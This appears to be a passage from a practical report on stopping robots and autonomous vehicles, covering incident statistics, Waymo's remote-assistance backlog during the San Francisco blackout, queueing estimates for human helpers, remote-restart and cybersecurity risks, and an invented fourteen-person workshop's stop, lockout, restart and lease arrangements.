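Institutions were responsible for most of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 incidents, government agencies intervened in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. In the other 32, a technical cutoff inside the system stopped it.

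California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways after they drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). The order dates from 11 November. Waymo then took its cars off freeways everywhere else too, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

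In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have used an existing stop but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something was missing, and what was missing depended on the kind of harm.

| Kind of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

The large legal share depends partly on a rule that made the models classify harm from deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, although Perez accepts that no technology can reliably screen such content in advance. There is also no figure for how often the two models agreed on whether a gap was legal or technical.

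Only 9 of the 51 technical gaps in the physical row involved robots. Another 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice, and 15 involved vehicles. One of the nine robot gaps involved a security robot that ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall in 2016 and resumed its patrol once the path was clear. According to Perez, the missing technology was hazard detection good enough to prevent the collision. The row is therefore not evidence that workplace robots lack stop buttons.

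The share of incidents with a stop rose with the system's autonomy, from 18% for simple tools to 32% for systems that act over several steps with little supervision. Perez treats this result cautiously because the models' autonomy classifications often differed. Like accident files, the database probably misses most stops that prevented harm, so the 80% does not measure the chance that a dangerous robot keeps going.

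### How a robot gets help

Most stops in service are minor. A robot meets a problem it cannot resolve, slows down or halts, and calls somebody. That person looks at the situation, then gives advice, moves the robot or clears the obstacle, and the robot carries on.

A stopped robot may alert someone in the building. SoftBank Robotics' *How do I stop the Machine in an emergency?* describes a cleaning robot, supplied by the company, that sends an alert to a pager when someone presses its emergency stop. The person with the pager learns that the robot has stopped, but has to walk over to find out why. The robot's power stays on. To restart it, someone checks the surroundings, twists the emergency stop button until it springs up and presses the start/stop button.

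Driverless vehicles send their requests for help much further. In early 2026, Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, and six other companies described their remote staff in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. According to Motional's letter, when one of its cars meets a problem, such as unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops safely and sends the remote centre a description and a proposed plan. A remote agent approves the plan or suggests another route. The car checks its surroundings again before moving, and does not move if something is in the way. If advice doesn't solve the problem, the company can send someone to the car.

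Waymo's letter describes a similar arrangement. Software assigns each request to a free agent with the right training, who answers and then returns to the pool rather than watching a particular car. The average reply takes seconds, and in most cases the car resolves the problem itself before an agent answers. A specialist team in the United States handles collisions, contact with the police and towing.

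The companies differ on whether remote staff may drive the vehicles. Aurora's agents can only give advice. As a last resort, Tesla's can take direct control of a stationary car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February had used it only in training.

The difference between remote advice and remote driving matters to a firm that leases a robot. When a remote operator only advises the robot, its own sensors still check the way ahead. Remote driving can free a robot from an awkward spot, but it makes the distant operator responsible for the safety of anyone standing nearby.

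### How many robots one person can help

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February the company had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for some 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43.

Warehouses can't use that ratio as a guide, because it depends on how often the cars call for help and how long each call takes. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. Waymo called such figures trade secrets. Motional disclosed, though, that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. This suggests that its cars got better at driving around obstacles, but it doesn't show whether, or by how much, the total number of calls fell.

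Buyers can find even fewer comparable public figures for warehouse, delivery, cleaning and humanoid robots. Gao and colleagues define a robot's autonomy by how much its work, recovery and continued operation depend on human help, so a supplier who calls a robot autonomous without giving its call rate has left out the main evidence for that claim.

A buyer can ask the supplier for three numbers from a site with similar work: calls for help per robot per hour, the average time until somebody responds, and the average time to fix the problem. If the supplier has none, the buyer can collect them by keeping a notebook beside the robot during a two-week trial. The notebook should include calls that a passing colleague dealt with in ten seconds, since those also interrupt someone's work.

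### When hundreds of cars needed the same helpers

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the surge in requests created a backlog.

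According to Waymo's (2026) filing with California's utilities commission, some traffic signals were out by noon, and the cars handled this for hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for help began to far exceed their usual number, and replies slowed. The company suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96% of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. The count includes stops caused by ordinary congestion as well as by dark signals. Some accounts mistook the number of stops for the number of cars and reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

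The few Waymo cars that did not move in time delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation, according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026). City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo's crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, and emergency workers had to move two themselves.

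Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. The filing supports that view. The cars waited for human help in uncertain situations, as designed, but the company had too few people to handle so many requests at once. The company also took nearly an hour to suspend the service after the requests surged.

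Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there need to send fewer requests. According to its letter, Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of robotaxis in service if they cannot keep up. Since July, California law has required driverless car companies to staff a phone line on which emergency workers can reach a human within 30 seconds.

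A warehouse could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If the wireless network fails, every robot may stop at once, and the supplier's helpline may be busy with other customers on the same cloud service. The firm needs somebody on site who can move a robot out of a fire exit without waiting for the helpline. It also needs a rule, like Zoox's, for taking robots out of use when nobody is free to help them.

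### Six robots and one helper

Suppose six robots together make nine calls for help an hour, and each call takes four minutes to handle. One helper is then busy for 36 minutes an hour, or 60% of the time. Some robots still have to wait, because calls do not arrive evenly and some come while the helper is dealing with another robot.

The simplest queueing formula gives the average wait:

W = s × u ÷ (1 − u)

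Here s is the average time to fix a problem and u is the share of time the helper is busy. With nine calls an hour, the helper is busy 60% of the time and W is 4 × 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 6 minutes. With twelve calls, a third more, the helper is busy 80% of the time and W is 4 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 16 minutes, more than two and a half times as long.

The formula assumes that calls arrive at random and independently, that fixing times vary widely around the average, and that the helper takes calls in order and does nothing else. If every fix took exactly four minutes, the waits would halve to 3 and 8 minutes.

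The model also assumes that calls keep coming at the same rate however many robots are already waiting for help. This is reasonable for a fleet of hundreds but not for six robots, because a waiting robot cannot make another call. A version of the model that allows for this gives shorter waits for the same number of calls.

| Calls an hour | Helper busy | Average wait, simple formula | Average wait, allowing for only six robots | Robots standing still, on average |
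|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 2.7 min | 1.8 min | 0.6 |
| 9 | 60% | 6 min | 3.2 min | 1.1 |
| 12 | 80% | 16 min | 5.6 min | 1.9 |
| 14 | 93% | 56 min | 8.7 min | 3.0 |

The last column, also from the six-robot version, matters most to an owner because it shows how many robots are out of action. At twelve calls an hour, almost two of the six are out of action at any moment, and at fourteen, three are. The waits look tolerable only because so many robots are already stopped and cannot call again.

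Shortening each fix reduces the wait a lot. If better instructions or a tool kept beside the aisle cut the average fix from four minutes to three, the wait calculated with the simple formula at twelve calls an hour would fall from 16 minutes to 4.5.

The model also leaves out the helper's other work. If the same person spends 20 minutes with a customer, every call during that time has to wait. Stops with a shared cause are worse. If a network failure stops all six robots at once and each takes four minutes to restart, the first gets help immediately and the last waits 20 minutes. The average wait is 10 minutes, even if the helper was free when the failure happened.

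These waits are acceptable only for robots that have stopped harmlessly. A person who is trapped or in a robot's path cannot wait for a helper to respond, so an emergency stop has to work without one.

### Stops that nobody needed

Some calls for help are unnecessary. Waymo's cars request advice in ambiguous situations even when they could confidently proceed, and the company says in its filing that without an expert review, nobody can be sure whether help was necessary in each stop. A high call rate may therefore reflect a low threshold for requesting help rather than poor performance.

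But an unneeded stop can block an aisle or, as in San Francisco, an ambulance. It also takes up the helper's time, so robots with real problems wait longer. As with false warnings, a helper who gets too many needless calls may start pressing "resume" without looking.

Making a robot less cautious is a risky way to reduce these calls for help. Waymo's blackout marking is a better model because it gives the cars information they lacked. In a warehouse, moving a shiny trolley that the scanner misreads would also reduce calls without changing the safety settings.

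To find unneeded stops, a firm can record whether, after each stop, the robot carried on by itself, somebody only pressed "resume", or somebody had to clear, move or repair something. The stops that needed only a press of "resume" deserve the most attention. If they keep increasing at one spot, something there probably needs to change.

### Restarting a robot from somewhere else

All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his report cites an incident that casts doubt on this. According to US accident investigators, a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The car's own checks did not prevent the mistake, although one incident does not show how often such checks fail.

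A remote agent who uses a robot truck's sensors to spot and block an unsafe restart depends on the same view that failed under the forks in the Washington accident.

The agent also sees the video slightly late. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey lists average one-way delays of roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds, and a worst case of 500 for May Mobility, a company that runs driverless shuttles. A person can walk 0.8 metres in half a second, and the agent's thinking time adds to the delay. The companies reply that delay matters little when the car makes the final decision. This is a fair point when the agent only advises the car, but much less so when the agent drives it remotely. A camera that points the wrong way is a bigger problem than delay.

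The person beside the robot should control whether it can restart. Before reaching in, she should press the emergency stop or, if the job requires it, take the key and lock the machine out. A remote operator should not be able to reset the emergency stop. When she has finished and stepped clear, she should tell the operator and release the stop herself. If nobody is beside the robot, it should stay where it is until somebody arrives or the operator can see the whole area around it.

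If the technician on the phone cannot say whether anyone can move the truck while its red button is pressed, the wholesaler's worker should assume somebody can and disconnect the battery.

### Lost connections and hacked access

A remote helper can't help when the connection fails, so the robot needs a safe way to manage alone. The companies in Markey's investigation say their vehicles stop or pull over if they lose contact. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith distinguishes cars that keep moving safely or reach a stable, low-risk stop while they wait for help from cars that simply pause where they are. He has argued for years that the definition of a low-risk stop needs a minimum standard, and he sees the cars that stood in San Francisco's junctions as an example of why.

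A watchdog timer makes a robot stop when its stop signal disappears, but it does not ensure that the robot stops somewhere sensible. A warehouse has no ready-made place for a robot to pull over, so the firm can choose places in advance where a robot that loses its connection may wait, away from fire exits, doorways and blind corners. It should then test the plan by switching off the wireless network while the robots are running and checking where they stop.

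Remote access also gives intruders a way in. Waymo and Tesla require staff to log in with a physical security device as well as a password or similar check, and both encrypt the link to the car. Waymo limits each account to the functions its holder has qualified for. Tesla staff cannot choose when to connect to a car, because software assigns the connection. Zoox runs its link over a private wireless network. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote programme, including its cybersecurity, in 2025, but most of these details come from the companies themselves.

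Aurora's approach is the simplest to trust because its lorries accept no remote steering, braking or acceleration, so according to the company an intruder could not drive one. A small firm can likewise have its supplier remove any remote function the firm does not need. An intruder who can restart a robot, raise its speed or shrink its scanner zones can get somebody hurt, whereas one who can only pause it is a nuisance.

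For the remote functions that remain, the firm can ask for a separate login for each technician, a record of every session, and remote control that stays off until somebody on site switches it on. If technicians share a password, the firm cannot tell who restarted the robot, and a technician who has left the supplier may still be able to restart it. The emergency stop should work with the network cable unplugged, and the supplier can demonstrate this at delivery.

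## Assigning the duties in a firm of fourteen people

The firm in this example is an invented metal workshop in an EU country. It has fourteen staff, a fenced robot arm that loads a milling machine, and two leased mobile robots that carry crates of parts to the packing bench. Twelve people work from 7 a.m. to 3 p.m. and two from 3 p.m. to 11 p.m.

Joost owns the firm and Marit runs the workshop. Anja maintains the machines, Milan operates the arm, and Sofie is a welder and the firm's designated safety worker. Ines and Piet work the evening shift. The other seven have no duties with the robots but walk past them all day.

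In the tables, "law" means that European law requires the step, or US law where the entry says so. "Evidence" means that accidents, injury records or experiments support the step. "Judgement" covers everything else, including makers' instructions, although a firm that ignored those would struggle to defend itself after an accident.

### Five powers and who holds them

| Power | Day: holder, deputy | Evening: holder, deputy | Condition | Rests on |
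|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing the stop | Everyone, visitors included | Everyone, visitors included | Nobody has to ask first | Law in serious and imminent danger, otherwise judgement |
| Locking out energy | Anja, Milan | Ines, Piet | Everyone who goes in fits and removes their own lock | Evidence and US law |
| Approving a restart | Marit, Sofie | Piet, Ines | The approver can see the robot, knows why it stopped and did not do the repair | Judgement |
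| Changing settings or software | Anja, Milan | Anja, Milan, so changes wait until morning | Whichever of them did not make the change repeats the tests | Judgement |
| Withdrawing the robot from use | Joost, Marit | Ines, Piet | Joost and Anja both sign before it returns | Law for the employer's duty, judgement for the rest |

The restart row omits Joost because he promises customers their delivery dates and so has the most to gain from a quick restart. He can take a robot out of use on his own but needs Anja's signature to bring it back. Marit signs for Joost when he is on holiday, and Milan signs for Anja when she is.

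In the evening, when Ines or Piet goes in to clear a jam, the other stands outside with a stop within reach and then approves the restart. When one of them is ill, the other parks the mobile robots, locks out the arm and does other work. The firm accepts the loss of an evening's robot output because people trapped by robots have lain undiscovered when nobody else was near. If the holder of a power and their deputy are both away, nobody uses that power, and any robot that needs it stays off.

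MiR's *Train users* sorts people by what they do with the robot. Indirect users only walk past it, direct users load it and give it jobs, operators maintain it and edit its map, and commissioners assess the risks and test the brakes. The workshop can use these groups to plan training, but they describe tasks and skills rather than the authority to approve a restart. MiR makes operators responsible for seeing that visitors get a safety briefing, and the evening shift has no one trained as an operator, so Ines needs that training or the shift cannot have visitors. She can have the training without a login that lets her change the map.

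A visitor's briefing takes two minutes. MiR wants visitors to know that the robot drives around obstacles, brakes when somebody enters its protective zone, and starts again when the zone is clear. They also need to know where it runs and what to do in an emergency. The workshop also shows visitors the nearest red button and tells them to press it if anything looks wrong. A delivery driver who comes in for a signature gets the same briefing or waits at the door. According to ANSI, the US standards institute, the American mobile robot standard is mainly for places where the people who deal with the robots have been trained.

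### What to do when something goes wrong

The workshop fixes a copy of this table to the arm's fence and to each mobile robot's charging station.

| Event | First action | Who decides what happens next | Forbidden | Who may restart | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jam | Press the emergency stop, then lock out before reaching in | Lockout holder | Reaching in while a sensor could restart the robot | Restart approver | Evidence |
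| Dropped load | Press the emergency stop and keep people back | Lockout holder | Standing under anything the robot still holds | Restart approver, once the floor and gripper are clear | Judgement |
| Blocked route | Pause the robot, then move the obstacle | Whoever is nearest | Pushing the robot without training | Whoever paused it, after stepping clear | Judgement |
| Lost connection | Leave the robot alone unless it blocks an exit | Restart approver | Working on a robot that could start when the network returns | Restart approver, one robot at a time | Judgement |
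| Unexplained movement | Press the emergency stop and keep everyone away | Holder of the power to withdraw | Running it again to see whether it does the same thing | Nobody until Joost and Anja sign | Law and judgement |
| Trapped person | Press the emergency stop before pulling, then call an ambulance | Nearest trained person, until rescuers arrive | Restarting the robot's job to free the person | Nobody until Joost and Anja sign | Evidence |
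| Fire alarm | Leave, pressing a stop only if it is on the way | Marit by day, Ines in the evening | Going back to move a robot | Restart approver, once people may re-enter | Law for the evacuation, judgement for the robots |
| Software update | Take the robot out of service | Anja | Updating in the evening, or normal work before the retest | Restart approver, after the retest | Judgement |

Staff will confuse a blocked route, such as a crate in the aisle, with a jam, such as a strap caught on the robot. The strap counts as a jam even if it looks trivial, because someone has to put their hands on the machine to remove it, and removing it may unblock the scanner at the same moment. For a mobile robot, lockout means disconnecting the battery and fitting a lock so that nobody can reconnect it. If the leased model has no place for a lock, the supplier needs to provide one.

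After a robot drops a load, a part still in the gripper can be as dangerous as the one on the floor. Agilent's *Direct Drive Robot User Guide*, for a laboratory robot, tells users to remove anything that fell, then release what the gripper still holds into their hand and return it to the pickup point. A steel part is too heavy to release into a hand, so Anja supports it from below before she opens the gripper. The *Cobot Workplace Safety Checklists* (2022), from the Centre for Work Health and Safety in New South Wales, Australia, ask whether a gripper will hold its load during a power failure if a dropped load would be dangerous. Joost should ask this before he buys the arm.

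The German robot maker Magazino has one function for both fires and lost connections. According to Magazino's *How to use the fire alarm in ARC*, a user can trigger it for all the robots in a zone, and a robot triggers it by itself after several minutes without a network. Each robot finishes handling its current item, stops and releases its drive brakes so that people can push it aside. Releasing the brakes is dangerous on a ramp. The function is not linked to the building's fire alarm and is off by default. After a stop, somebody has to clear an error on each robot separately, which is safer than restarting the whole fleet at once.

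A robot that stops in a doorway can block the way out during a fire. MiR's *In case of fire* recommends a plan that keeps robots from stopping in front of emergency exits, fire extinguishers and first aid equipment. The workshop plans routes and waiting places that avoid all three, so nobody has to remember the robots when the alarm sounds.

Freeing a person trapped by the arm takes preparation. Universal Robots' *Inspection And Maintenance Plan* describes a mode called Backdrive, in which someone moves the arm by hand while the joint brakes release where necessary. Backdrive needs the power on, so using it may mean releasing the emergency stop while the person is still pinned. The arm is heavy to move in this mode. The supplier should demonstrate the rescue on the installed arm, and Anja should write the rescue instructions from what she sees, including who may release the stop and when.

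Restarting also needs a routine, because releasing the stop can itself set a robot moving. Magazino (2025) tells users to check that unlocking the button creates no hazard, turn it, and hold a second button for two seconds, after which the robot resumes its work. University of Hertfordshire's *Initialisation and recovery* warns that its research robot may still have its old destination set and drive off the moment somebody releases the stop. The workshop's restart card has six steps:

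1. Find out why the robot stopped.
2. Look all round it and underneath it, and get a spoken "clear" from everyone who was working on it.
3. Remove fallen parts, tools and locks. Each person removes their own lock.
4. Cancel the old job on the screen, if the robot allows this while stopped.
5. Release the stop and restart from outside the robot's reach.
6. Watch the first movement with a hand near a stop.

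### Before the first working day

European law requires Joost to assess the risks before anyone works beside the robots. Anja leads the assessment, with Milan, Sofie, Ines and somebody from the packing bench. OSHA advises that everyone on the team sign the result. It also advises assessing each robot separately, even if two look identical, because one may stand beside a wall and the other beside a walkway. Only one of the workshop's two mobile robots passes through a narrow gap between the milling machine and a steel rack.

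The Centre for Work Health and Safety's *Guidelines for Safe Collaborative Robot Design and Implementation* (2022) include a scoring method that a small firm can manage. The team gives each hazard 1 to 3 points for severity, 1 to 3 for likelihood and 1 to 3 for how hard it is to notice in time, then multiplies the three numbers. A score of 9 to 18 means the hazard is high priority, and a score of 27 means it needs immediate action.

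Suppose Piet pulls a strap from under a mobile robot in the evening. The team scores this 3 × 2 × 3 = 18. Disconnecting the battery first reduces the likelihood from 2 to 1 and the total to 9, which is still high. Also using a long hook to keep his hands away from the wheels might reduce the severity from 3 to 2 and the total to 6.

The scores are opinions, and multiplying them can hide a serious hazard. A hazard that could kill but is unlikely and easy to notice scores 3 × 1 × 1 = 3, the same as a likely bruise. The Centre therefore asks for specific attention to any hazard with a 3 in any column. The detection column in its blank form has a heading about likelihood by mistake, so the team should follow the written instructions instead.

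Next, Joost collects the supplier's documents. According to MiR's *System manufacturer*, whoever builds the robot into a working system must document a risk assessment, write instructions for the user and, in the EU, issue a declaration of conformity. Joost also asks for a list of the safety settings and their checksum, a short code calculated from the settings. If the code changes, somebody has changed a setting. OSHA recommends checksums as a quick check, and they suit a firm that cannot read a safety program line by line. Joost keeps the robot in its crate until he has all of these documents.

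The next duty is testing the stops. The European work equipment directive requires a competent person to inspect equipment before first use if its safety depends on how it was installed, as with a fenced arm. The makers mostly use their own judgement to choose the tests.

For the arm, Universal Robots' *Pre-Use Assessment* requires tests of every connected safety device before first use and after any modification. The emergency stop must halt the arm and engage its brakes. In manual mode, the arm must move only while somebody holds the enabling switch, and only at reduced speed. An installer could most easily skip testing whether the arm's emergency stop makes the whole installation safe. To test this, Anja presses the stop while the milling machine is running without a workpiece and checks that the spindle stops too.

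MiR's *Test braking distance* describes a test for mobile robots that needs only a tape measure, a cardboard box and about 3 by 10 metres of floor. The box is 20 centimetres high and 60 wide, roughly the cross-section of a person lying down. The tester drives the robot at the box, lets the scanner stop it and measures the remaining gap. MiR suggests a minimum gap of 215 millimetres, or 65 if people wear safety shoes. The workshop uses 215 because its visitors don't wear safety shoes, though its staff do.

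The tester makes five runs at each speed with the heaviest load and five with the lightest. With three forward speeds and two in reverse, that is 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 runs, plus ten in which the robot turns on the spot. At two minutes a run, testing each robot takes two hours. The supplier should run the tests and let Anja watch and measure. Any slope on the route needs its own runs.

This test measures only what happens when the scanner detects something, so the workshop adds its own test of what happens when a person has to press the button. Each employee stands at their usual place, facing their work, while a robot drives along an empty, taped-off aisle at 1.2 metres per second. When somebody calls out, the employee goes to the nearest button and presses it. The results below are invented and assume a braking distance of 0.3 metres.

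| Position | Time to press | Distance before the press | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milling machine, button in reach | 1 s | 1.2 m | 1.5 m |
| Packing bench | 2.5 s | 3.0 m | 3.3 m |
| Deburring bench, button 6 m away | 5 s | 6.0 m | 6.3 m |
| Deburring bench, robot at half speed | 5 s | 3.0 m | 3.1 m |
| Deburring bench, new wall button | 1 s | 1.2 m | 1.5 m |

MiR notes that braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so halving the speed cuts it to a quarter. Most of the reduction in total stopping distance, though, comes from the robot moving more slowly in the seconds before someone presses the button. Adding a wall button helps more, including when somebody is already trapped. No standard sets an acceptable total distance for a stop that relies on a person pressing a button. The workshop decides that nobody should have to walk more than two steps to reach one, and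 buys the wall button.

Each shift then has a drill in which a sack of rags stands in for a trapped colleague. The pause on the screen does not work, so people have to press the emergency stop, call for help and show how they would free the person. In the evening drill, Piet also switches off the wireless network and rings the supplier at 7 p.m. to find out who answers. The law requires emergency training, and the experiments on reaction times support practising from the real workstations, although none of them tested a drill.

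Finally, Joost, Anja and Sofie sign a one-page decision to start. It lists the robots, loads, routes, software versions and shifts it covers, and any of the three can refuse to sign. For the first two weeks it covers only the day shift, when Anja is in the building. Whether to require the signatures is a matter of judgement, since the law holds Joost responsible either way.

The decision lapses for the affected robot if:

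- a stop button, scanner or brake fails a test
- the robot hits somebody or something, or moves for no known reason
- somebody changes its software, speed, load or route, or the checksum no longer matches
- the floor or layout changes, including a cutting oil spill that nobody can clean up properly
- only one person is on shift
- nobody answers the supplier's emergency line.

Most of these follow from the makers' instructions or from the Centre's list of reasons to repeat a risk assessment, which includes near misses. The workshop added the last two itself. If the problem is that only one person is on shift or that nobody answers the supplier's line, the decision takes effect again once that problem ends. The others require new tests and new signatures.

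### The log, the retests and later changes

The log is a notebook on a string beside the charging stations. Magazino's *TORU 5.5 Troubleshooting* (2025) lists what its support staff need from a caller: name, company, robot number, time, error message and description. The workshop uses the last four as columns and adds the cause, the minutes lost, who approved the restart and whether the robot needed more than a press of "resume".

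The record leaves out who pressed the stop because a column of names would soon look like a list of offenders, and in a firm of fourteen everybody will know anyway. After an injury, Sofie writes a fuller account that also covers staffing, workload and what the lights and screens showed.

| How often | Test | Who | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | Look for cracks and scratches on the mobile robots' scanners | Milan | Judgement (MiR) |
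| Monthly | Press the arm's emergency stop, compare its safety settings with the risk assessment, and try Backdrive on every joint | Anja | Judgement (Universal Robots) |
| Monthly | Check the mobile robots' lights and loudspeakers | Milan | Judgement (MiR) |
| Every three months | Press every emergency stop, Stop and Restart button on the mobile robots | Ines | Judgement (MiR) |
| Every six months | Repeat the brake test | Supplier, with Anja | Judgement (MiR) |
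| Every six months | Repeat the drill on both shifts | Sofie | Judgement |
| Yearly | Review the risk assessment, the log and the lockout procedure | Joost, Sofie and an outsider | US law for lockout, judgement for the rest |

The mobile robots' intervals come from MiR's *Periodic maintenance tasks for operators*, which covers a pallet truck, so the supplier should confirm them for the leased model. In the three-monthly test, Ines checks that the status lights turn red, the Restart button lights up and a message appears on the screen. This test confirms that the button works but doesn't measure how far the robot rolls afterwards, so the brake test has to stay on the list.

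The arm's stopping time may also need retesting. According to Universal Robots' *Testing Stopping Performance*, the guards may have to be moved if the arm takes longer to stop. The firm can skip this test if its protection relies on the arm's own limits on stopping time or distance, because the arm then monitors them continuously.

Whoever makes a change writes it down. Anja or Milan then repeats the tests it affects, but neither tests their own change. If Marit moves the packing bench, the people there repeat the button test. Taller crates require new brake tests, since MiR lists the load's weight and position among the factors that affect braking. An update requires all the tests, even if the supplier calls it minor. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Robotics Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) advises a risk assessment before and after a firm installs or updates a robot.

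MiR warns that changing its robots' scanner zones requires a new CE certification, and tells users not to modify the safety system unless a competent third party evaluates the result. Anja's and Milan's settings logins should therefore let them change routes and ordinary speeds but not the safety configuration.

### What the lease must settle

The evening shift needs to know who will answer a call for help at 7 p.m. The lease should give a telephone number, the hours when someone who knows the robot will answer, and a maximum time to answer. If the supplier's staff go home at five, the lease should state that, and the workshop then plans for evenings without help. If the robot has a fault that Ines and Piet can't clear, it stays out of use until morning.

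The lease should also specify who has to fix each fault. Magazino's support portal marks each case "Service by Magazino" or "Service by Customer", according to the company's *Communication channels TORU*. With a label like this, Piet would know whether to wait for a technician or fetch Anja in the morning.

Remote movement needs a separate clause. Magazino's service staff can reach individual robots over the internet for maintenance and troubleshooting, and a supplier that leases out robots will probably want similar access. The workshop lets the supplier read data and diagnose faults at any time, but allows remote movement only if someone on site has enabled it, can see the robot and stays on the phone. The supplier may never release a stop remotely. If the supplier refuses these terms, Joost should lease a different robot.

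The workshop also needs the robots' logs, especially after an accident, when the supplier may have reasons to withhold them. The EU's Data Act generally gives a firm that leases a connected machine a right to the data the machine generates. The lease can make this right practical by requiring the supplier to provide a readable copy within one working day and forbidding it to delete or overwrite anything from the day of an injury.

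The workshop asks the supplier for ten working days' notice of any update, a plain-language description, the new checksum and a statement of whether any safety function changes. The supplier installs nothing until Anja agrees to a date. An urgent security fix can come sooner, but the robot stays parked until she has tested it. Ten days is arbitrary, but it gives her time to book a morning for the tests.

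The lease should also suspend the rent while a robot is out of use because of a suspected defect, until the supplier has explained the fault. If the workshop has to keep paying, Joost has a reason to bring the robot back early. Apart from access to the data, all of these terms rest on judgement. A customer with two robots may not get every one of them, so the workshop should insist on the limits on remote movement.

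### Comparison with published programmes

Microsoft's safety programme for the robots in its laboratories and buildings requires staff to send a risk assessment form to the company's safety office and get its approval before work starts. They also need a start-up plan with mechanical, electrical and operational tests, both with and without power. They must lock out a robot cell before going in to clear a jam or even to clean, so Microsoft does not allow the exception for quick jobs that the US lockout rule allows. Somebody must keep a mobile service robot in direct view if it has no fixed route.

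The workshop copies the lockout rule because it is simpler than deciding each time whether a job is minor. It can't copy the safety office, so Sofie's signature is the nearest substitute. But Joost pays her wages, so once a year the workshop asks an outsider to check the log and watch someone clear a jam. The outsider could be the insurer's adviser or another firm's maintenance fitter, who gets the same favour in return.

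Free official guidance is useful but rarely written for small firms. The Centre's template suggests a team drawn from areas such as quality, testing, design and purchasing. In the workshop, Anja would cover most of these. The template does list working alone and working after hours as hazards, and it includes a page for everyone the firm consulted to sign. OSHA's manual is far more thorough, but it is written for inspectors and still cites the 2012 edition of the American robot standard.

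A3 (2026), the US automation trade association, published a 77-page standards document in April for firms that use mobile robots. It covers risk assessment and the management of changes to the robot and its surroundings. An older guide for users of robot arms, the Robotic Industries Association's *Technical Report for Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (2019), has chapters on contracts, acceptance tests and the division of roles at start-up. Neither document is binding on a European workshop, but the A3 document costs only $165, little compared with the price of a robot.

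The University of Illinois' *Robotics Safety* may have the most useful advice for a small firm. It recommends lists of authorised users and written procedures of no more than nine steps, with a sign-off and a date for the next review. Illinois and Microsoft both give much more attention to who may work with a robot than to who may restart one after a stop, so the workshop had to write the restart part of its table without an example to follow.

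### Three objections

No table of duties can make an owner a check on himself. Joost hires the people who are supposed to refuse him, and if he tells Piet to restart a robot at 9 p.m., Piet will probably do it. The split signatures help in the more ordinary case, when Joost is in a hurry but not reckless and a second person makes him wait ten minutes. A restart without Anja's signature also shows up in the log that the outsider reads. If Joost ignores all this, the firm would be safer without the robots, because the only safeguards left are the worker's legal right to leave a dangerous area and a call to the labour inspectorate.

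If anyone can stop a robot, some stops will be needless. If there were three a week across three robots, at ten minutes each, the firm would lose half an hour a week, or 26 hours a year. Nobody seems to have published a count from a small workplace, and the real figure could be much higher in the first month, while people are nervous.

Wear on the emergency stop buttons is a smaller problem than MiR's warning might suggest. MiR replaces the buttons after 20 years, and one needless press a week over that time adds up to 1,040 presses. A worker who used the button as an ordinary pause, forty times a day, would reach that number in 26 working days, so this is the habit to prevent. If the log shows many stops at one place, Marit should look for the cause there before she talks to anyone about pressing the button too often.

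Paperwork does not stop robots. The car parts plant where Regina Elsea died had an illustrated lockout procedure, and supervisors walked past it. According to the Centre's checklists, operators sometimes get round safety procedures that frustrate them and don't fit everyday work. The workshop therefore keeps only papers that lead somebody to do something physical, such as fit a lock, measure a gap or press a button. Staff need the two tables and the restart card in front of them, and the rest can stay in a folder. If Ines and Piet find in the first month that they skip a step every evening, Anja should change the step or the machine, because a rule they both ignore gives no protection and makes the other rules easier to ignore.
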